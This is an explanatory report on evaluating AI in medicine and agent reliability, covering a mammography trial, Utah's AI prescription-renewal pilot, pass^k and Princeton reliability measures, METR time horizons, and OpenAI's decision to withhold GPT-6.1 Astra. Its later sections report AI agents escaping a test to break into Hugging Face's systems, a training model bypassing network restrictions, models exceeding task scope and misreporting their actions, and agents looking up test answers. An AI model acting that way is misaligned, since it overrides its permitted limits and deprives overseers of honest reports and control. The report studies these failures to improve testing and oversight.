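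The gain in sensitivity may partly reflect the detection of harmless cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and interval cancers, so finding extra cancers that would never have caused symptoms raises it. In an interim analysis, screening had found 244 cancers with AI, of which 60 were "in situ", meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue, and 203 without AI, of which 38 were in situ. Some in situ cancers never spread. But invasive cancers also rose, from 165 without AI to 184 with it, so harmless cancers probably don't explain the whole difference.

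### Who decides how much worse is acceptable?

At the control group's rate, a 20% margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. In return, AI reduces radiologists' reading workload, by 44% in the interim analysis. A health service with too few radiologists could use that time to shorten waiting lists or examine suspicious cases more carefully, which might prevent more harm than any extra missed cancers cause. It could instead spend less on screening.

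Statistics cannot settle whether this exchange is worthwhile. The researchers who design a trial normally propose the margin, and an ethics committee or regulator may question it. The people who choose the margin may be those who gain most from a lighter workload, while the women whose cancers might go undetected usually have no direct say. It would be fairer to state the margin as extra undetected cancers per 100,000 women and ask women eligible for screening whether they would accept it.

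A smaller margin would need a much bigger trial. With a 15% margin, MASAI would have failed on the same results, because its confidence interval reached 1.18, above the limit of 1.15. A strict margin can therefore keep a useful system out of hospitals because nobody can afford to test it. This may be a reason to accept a 20% margin at first and keep counting interval cancers after hospitals adopt the system.

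The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so its result doesn't show that the software could replace them. It also doesn't show how the radiologists would behave after five years of seeing the software's low-risk ratings turn out to be right. If they began to look less carefully at mammograms rated low-risk, the only human reader would be more likely to miss a cancer that the software had missed.

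### Utah's prescription pilot

The main evidence for IDx-DR and MASAI had to come before wider use, but Utah has chosen to collect evidence while a system treats paying patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies that want to test AI, and has waived some for Doctronic, a company whose system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any change in the patient's health. It then either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy or passes the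 case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Supervision falls in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, whereas the agreement counts 250 patients in total. Checking 250 per class would be a stronger test. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and doctors may never check a renewal of some of the rarer drugs before the system acts alone.

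The system can't issue new prescriptions, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, and the company excluded all injections. But some of the drugs it can renew can be harmful, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, several antidepressants, and flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

Even a perfect result in phase one would leave a lot of doubt. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a dangerous renewal would put the rate below about 1.2%, and 1,250 patients would put it below about one in 400. Phase three is weaker still at finding rare errors. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are dangerous. Doctors checking 10% at random would have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten, and doctors checking 5% would have a 60% chance. Any dangerous renewals they did see would reach them only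 after the patients could have collected the drugs.

### What agreement with doctors measures

Doctronic's application reported that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of cases, but that figure came from 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of those consultations.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. When the system didn't recommend renewal, doctors agreed with 69% of its decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

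Out of 100 requests, the system would recommend renewing 72. The first doctor would question six or seven of these, and both doctors would question about two. The system would hold back the other 28, about nine of which could have gone ahead.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it, though a second doctor might have objected to some renewals that the first approved. A fairer method would have two doctors judge the same random sample without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. This would also measure how often doctors agree with each other, which limits how closely any system can match them both.

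Company doctors made these judgments, and the state has since started an independent review. The company doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the AI didn't ask the right question, the doctor might approve the AI's mistake, and an independent doctor who saw only the same file could miss it too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. Checking even a sample of cases against full records would show how often the AI misses something important.

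The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often its system agrees with doctors but sets no minimum rate. The state's letter to its medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), requires "consistent safety" before phase two but gives no number. The state did set thresholds for a second company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fall below both thresholds, whether the figure used is 91% or 97%.

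Legion's pass mark prevents officials from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was good enough, but it treats minor and serious disagreements alike. Utah grades the disagreements in Doctronic's pilot by risk, and about three months in, none ranked above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it said that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits and that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses.

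### Objections and liability

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused the next day, because a doctor was still checking every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen when the checks stopped.

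The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently. A refill request may also give a doctor the chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper oversight by a doctor put patients at risk.

Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so its system should be compared with that practice rather than with a thorough consultation. Some patients also run out of medicine because they can't reach a doctor, and stopping a blood-pressure drug can be dangerous. These are good reasons to test the system, but they don't show that it is safer than current practice, and nobody has randomly assigned patients to one or the other. One of Doctronic's founders has nevertheless called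 the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim that a few hundred supervised cases can't support.

The law on mistakes by the AI is unsettled. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the state won't discipline doctors just for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, but injured patients can still sue the company. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it's unclear whether the company would have the same responsibility as a doctor, because courts haven't yet had to decide. Utah could have reduced this doubt by requiring Doctronic in the contract to accept a doctor's liability, much as the maker of IDx-DR has done for its device.

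About seven months into the pilot, the system was still in phase one. Utah meanwhile started a joint working group with the licensing board and expanded the experiment. By October 2026 there were four pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### Products that change after approval

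IDx-DR's makers couldn't alter the software during its trial, so the results apply to one fixed product. Doctronic, by contrast, promises in its proposal to update its system regularly and to use treatment results in the AI's training. One founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after doctors found it too cautious. That may be sensible, but the system would probably also approve more prescriptions it shouldn't, just as a dog that alerts more readily gives more false alerts. The doctors would then have checked a more cautious system than the one in use. The agreement doesn't require an updated system to return to phase one.

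The FDA normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves every few months, so in 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one and what result the change must achieve, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

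For an eye test like IDx-DR, a plan might cover a new model of camera. The manufacturer could commit to testing the camera on 200 people with the disease and releasing the update only if the whole confidence interval for sensitivity was above 75%. Adding a diagnosis of glaucoma would need a new application because that would be a new purpose for the device.

If such a plan allows each update a rate of missed cancers up to 20% higher than that of the version before it, three updates could all pass and together raise the rate by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Comparing each update with the original version, or with a fixed minimum standard, prevents the increases from compounding.

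Language models are harder to fit into this kind of plan. An eye test has three possible outputs, and testers can count how often each is right. A language model can produce almost any question or answer, so a change meant to improve its questions about allergies might also affect how it responds to a patient who mentions chest pain. If the company rents the model from another firm, that firm may decide when the model changes. The FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2024 to discuss devices that use generative AI, and again a year later to discuss those for mental health. The FDA generally decides whether software is a medical device based on what its maker intends it to do, and using a language model doesn't exempt it.

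The FDA has nevertheless not intervened in Utah's pilot. In January it declined to comment on the pilot and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to step in. For now, Utah officials decide whether Doctronic's system can act without a doctor's prior approval, and they can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

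## Language-model agents under repeated testing

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools. At an airline, it might look up a booking, check the refund rules and pay the customer back. Developers often report its performance as a success rate, the share of test tasks it completed when it tried each one once. That figure doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again. An airline needs to know this because two customers with the same ticket and request should get the same answer.

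### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure of reliability over repeated trials, and a test of customer-service agents. Another language model plays the customer and follows a private script. In one script, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent has the company's rules and tools for reading and changing its database. There are 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each has only one correct outcome, so a program can score the agent by checking the final database and whether the customer got the right information.

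Pass^k is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent runs of every task, its chance of succeeding in all of eight is

0.9^8 = 43%

To have a 90% chance of getting through eight runs without a failure, it would need to succeed in 98.7% of single runs.

Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 54%.

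Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but less than a 0.01% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). Pass@k makes sense for writing code if an automatic test can pick out the attempt that works, but not for issuing refunds, where the customer can't choose a better attempt after receiving the wrong amount.

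OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 test, succeeded in about 61% of single runs in the shop. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was just under 25%. That figure would have been about 2% (0.61^8) if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always succeeded on the same 61% of tasks. So its failures were partly concentrated in particular tasks and partly unpredictable.

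GPT-4o is now an old model, but the problem has persisted. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models still struggled to complete τ-bench tasks reliably as the number of trials increased. Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026) applies it to τ-bench and to an extension with a wider range of customer behaviour and new tasks in telecoms and telehealth.

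The simulated customers in τ-bench are a weakness of the test, because an agent that handles them well may not handle people well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customers and measured how much the simulated customers differed from them.

### Why repeated runs differ

Rounding differences can make a model's runs diverge even at a temperature of zero. Rabanser and colleagues note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In τ-bench, the customer's wording also varies because Yao's team set the temperature to one for the model playing the customer, and to zero for the agent.

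Small differences matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that answers a single question. If changing one word in a search brings up a different web page, every later step may depend on what that page contains.

### The Princeton measures

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to create twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives the main ones.

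| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed | Four successes in five runs: 0.36 |
| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its average | Standard deviation half the average: 0.61 |
| Robustness | Success rate in changed conditions divided by the normal rate, up to 1 | 68% instead of 80%: 0.85 |
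| Predictability | 1 − (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | 90% confident but wrong: 0.19 |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) | Violations in 2% of tasks, severity 0.5: 0.99 |

Outcome consistency and predictability are averages over many tasks. The consistency score also depends on whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time, and in the same order. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

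Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it reports 70% confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence for every one is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

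An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. An agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% on every task would score 0.64 both before and after, while its pass^8 would rise from almost zero to 43%. Using five runs also makes an agent look a little more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score zero, but it would average 0.2 with five runs because four or five results would sometimes match by chance.

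The researchers corrected this measure after publishing an early version. Princeton's *Methodology* shows the old formula, which divided an estimate of the variation between runs by the most variation possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. With five runs, the estimate was always 1.25 times the supposed maximum unless all the runs agreed, so the formula gave −0.25, which the program replaced with zero. Four successes in five therefore scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the corrected results.

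### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24 τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key, and these errors may have caused some of the failures recorded in 2024.

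Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of the data. They asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing, and had GPT-4o look for rule violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Princeton reports that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker didn't yet cover Claude Opus 4.8.

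The gap between accuracy and reliability comes partly from how the researchers score reliability. On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but the reliability score only from 0.69 to 0.87. Every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, which left little room for improvement. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. Users may therefore have gained more from newer models than the reliability score suggests.

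The results on rewording are harder to dismiss. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but some did much worse when the same request was worded differently. Scores for handling rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the weakest agent lost about a quarter of its successes. The effect was larger on GAIA, where reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different search.

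Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare but still occurred. Five runs of each of 26 tasks are too few to measure how often they happen. If 1% of runs led to a severe violation, there would still be a 27% chance of seeing none in 130 independent runs.

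The severity scale is also lenient. The instructions tell GPT-4o to rate the exposure of personal data 6 to 8 out of 10 and call it "high". The researchers then count those scores as medium, with half the full weight. One agent on the leaderboard broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97 for safety.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cover only a small part of what agents do. They also connected the models to their tools in only one way for each test, and another set-up could change the results. Some products use a higher temperature to get better answers, so their agents may be less reliable than the same models were in these tests, which used a temperature of zero. The researchers argue that their measures could have given warning of several public failures, including one in which Replit's assistant deleted a database. That is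 plausible, but they based this on matching each failure to a measure, not on testing those products.

### Would a better agent need separate reliability tests?

Rabanser's team argues that accuracy ensures consistency only when it is nearly perfect, and that current models are far from that. They are responding to the objection that reliability will take care of itself as models improve, because an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. Bounds on pass^8 show how close to perfect the accuracy must be. For a given average accuracy, pass^8 is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent and highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others.

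| Average success rate | Lowest pass^8 | Highest pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 60% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

Average accuracy is a good guide to how reliably an agent performs over eight runs when the average is 99%, but a very poor one when it is 80%, roughly the best accuracy on the Princeton leaderboard.

The leaderboard partly supports both sides. The six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate, so accuracy is a fair guide to the overall ranking, though less so to particular measures. Two agents with accuracies of 71% and 75% scored 0.71 and 0.83 for outcome consistency, and the agent that handled rewording best was only 50% accurate. A company choosing between similar agents would therefore learn something from the separate tests.

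### Following instructions

The old standard for assistance dogs measured how often a dog obeyed a single command on the first request. But a customer-service agent has to follow its employer's rules and the customer's request at the same time. If it obeys each of ten rules 97% of the time, and its failures are independent, it obeys all ten only 74% of the time.

Completing a task doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could return an item without the customer confirmation that the rules require and still pass τ-bench, because the final database would be correct. When they removed the rulebook from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate in the shop fell only from 61% to 57%, which suggests that it had mostly been relying on common sense there. At the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, the success rate fell from 33% to 11%.

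In about 20 of the 36 GPT-4o failures examined in the shop, the agent had entered or reported the wrong details. In nine it had broken or misread the rules when making a decision, and in seven it had completed only part of a request. For example, one customer wanted wrong addresses corrected in all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one order.

The Princeton results from 2026 are more encouraging. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked whether agents had made unauthorised changes, charged the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them into exceptions. The compliance score, which is the share of tasks without a violation, ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 on the leaderboard, and six of the 15 agents scored at least 0.96. But if an airline used an agent that scored 0.99 to handle 10,000 requests a day, about 100 of them would still involve a violation.

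These checks cover permissions as well as results. Rabanser's team gives the example of an agent that skips the identity check because the caller offers a booking number. The caller may well be the right person, but someone who guessed a booking number could get through the same way. Under the judge's instructions, refusing a cancellation the rules forbid also counts as correct, much as a guide dog is right to ignore an unsafe "forward". An agent that refused everything could therefore score very well for compliance, so the score means little without the success rate.

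There is less evidence about whether agents keep to their rules during long tasks. Yao's team limited the agent to 30 actions per task, and Rabanser and colleagues note that existing tests usually last only minutes. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 actions has a 3% chance of doing so within 30 actions, but a 63% chance within 1,000. An agent's behaviour may also change during a long task. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became argumentative and professed feelings for users in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length. Newer systems still have trouble staying within their granted permissions, which was one reason OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 (see the next section).

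### Time horizons at stricter success rates

Agents can handle only much shorter tasks when they must succeed at a high rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

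To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any required success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours. The 80% horizon is only a little over one hour. Rounding it to one hour and extending the curve gives the following:

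| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | About 14 minutes |
| 99% | About 11 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 99% figure is especially fragile because the curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The fitted curve became steeper, so the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would then be about four minutes, roughly 20 times the figure in the table.

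This is one reason METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measuring it would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. One alternative curve METR tried assumes that a model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy, partly because research suggests people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. On that assumption, no model could have a 99.9% horizon.

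METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added this notice in May 2026 with a result for Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and none takes more than 30 hours. Even below 16 hours, the confidence intervals often range from half the estimate to twice the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven.

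METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon. If so, requiring a higher success rate mainly delays when models meet the requirement. An 80% horizon of one hour must double about 3.6 times to reach 12 hours, which would take about two years at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper. Growth may have been faster since 2024.

An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^8 on these tasks would therefore be at least about a third, compared with 0.4% if every attempt had a 50% chance of success. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could safely give it those.

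These figures all come mainly from software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. A firm can't use a programming horizon to decide how long an agent should work unsupervised on insurance claims.

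### Errors that models share

A company could use one model to check another's work, but this helps much less if both fail on the same tasks. METR says that models' performance on its tasks is correlated. This is limited evidence of shared errors, because models can fail on the same hard task in different ways, and a model may spot a mistake in work it couldn't have done itself.

As with pairs of mine-detection rats, two agents that each fail on 20% of tasks would both fail on 4% of them if their failures were independent, but on 11% if half of each agent's failures had a shared cause. To measure how well a checking model works, a company would have to give it real mistakes made by the first agent and count how many it catches.

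The Princeton safety scores depend on a checker of this kind. The agents tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the judge was GPT-4o, a closely related model. If both models fail to apply the same rule, the violation never appears in the results. Rabanser and colleagues say that using a language model as the judge raises reliability concerns of its own, and they want human validation of future safety scores.

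### Tests that an agent can recognise

Reactor operators taking a simulator test know that something is about to go wrong. An AI agent may also be able to tell that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would at work. If so, repeating the test won't reveal the difference.

Princeton researchers found that their own set-up revealed which test the agents were taking and let them find the answers. The file paths of some GAIA files included the test's name. Agents could also access a file containing the correct answer, and they often went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers removed the name and the answers from the files and blocked common sites that host the test. An agent that looks up the answer every time appears both accurate and consistent, so repeating the test would have made the false result look more convincing.

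METR uses software and human reviewers to check runs for signs that an agent got a good score without properly doing the task, and it rescores those runs. These checks catch only the tricks that someone recognises. Tests that resemble ordinary work are harder for an agent to identify as tests, and once the agent is in use, a company can also inspect a random sample of its work.

### How firms restrict their agents

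Many firms use agents that they don't consider reliable enough to work alone, and limit what the agents can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, of whom 86 had systems in production or in a pilot. They found that reliability was the main difficulty in development.

Of the 60 systems with data on how many steps they carried out before a person intervened, 68% carried out at most ten and 47% fewer than five. Such limits reduce the number of errors that can build up unseen. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 36% chance of completing 50.

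The teams also limited the damage an error could do. One agent that investigates faults in computer systems can write reports for engineers but can't change anything. Others make changes in an isolated copy, where automatic checks run before the changes reach the real system. One team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it. About half of the surveyed systems serve the firm's own employees, who can spot mistakes more easily than customers and would suffer less from them.

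Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had their agents follow a fixed sequence of tasks instead of making their own plans. For example, an agent that helps doctors obtain insurance approval looks up the patient's cover, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent does each task by itself but can't add others. This may make it less capable, but its developers have far fewer situations to test.

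People also check the output. Among the 31 systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human review, though with so small a sample the true share could be about 57% to 86%. Some teams have a language model rate its confidence in each answer, then send the doubtful answers to an expert and spot-check the rest. This works only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence in their own work predicted their failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Spot checks are therefore essential, because they may be the only way to find confident errors.

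Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. This makes it hard to tell whether a new model is an improvement. Some teams kept old models running because an upgrade would have broken the agent's work.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional contacts, so the percentages may not describe other firms or newer agents. They suggest that human oversight may remain a deliberate part of the design even as models improve. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and that team kept the agent in an isolated environment and tested the results rigorously.

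## OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Many firms restrict what their agents can do, but in September 2026 OpenAI withheld a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had designed it to finish harder tasks with less human help and planned to add it to ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October. OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks or tell users truthfully what it had done. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

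### The Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They were trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but nobody had authorised them to go outside the test.

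OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its security, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved, so OpenAI's reasons for not releasing it were separate from this incident.

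### What the tests found

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it continued without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

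*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. None of the press reports specifies the bar, the model's scores or the number of tests.

A comparison with too few runs could easily miss a doubling in how often a model exceeds its scope. If the old model did so in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%, OpenAI would need about 2,300 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

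GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. A test should count both how often the agent exceeds that scope and how often it stops when it was allowed to continue, just as a test of a detection dog should count both missed targets and false alerts.

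After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model an impossible or corrupted task. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, the model should stop and ask for help rather than exceed its scope. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But in September 2026, The Next Web reported on simulations that the UK AI Security Institute ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A pre-release GPT-6 Astra acted outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

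These results rank the same two models in opposite orders. Both could be correct, because the tests differed and ordinary users get the model with its safeguards on. But which model looks safer can depend on the test, and the only known results for GPT-6.1 Astra are OpenAI's own.

### Who decided, and what happened to the model

Jain explained the decision to the press, but the reports don't name the person or group that made it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's general procedure. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee can delay a release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie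 die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. In its November post, OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the difference matters because a company can lower a quality standard if its customers will accept a worse product, while a safety threshold should hold even when customers want the product anyway.

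OpenAI said it hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November, about seven weeks after deciding not to release GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Without the scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell how far the new version has corrected the two problems.

### Safety cases for training

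On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published guidelines for a different stage of development, training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, which can also reward cheating if the scoring is careless.

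The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main technical proposals. Developers should

- check the training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them
- have models try to escape from the training environment, so that engineers can find and close the gaps
- monitor agents as they work and keep records that nobody can alter
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds".

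Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should also stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

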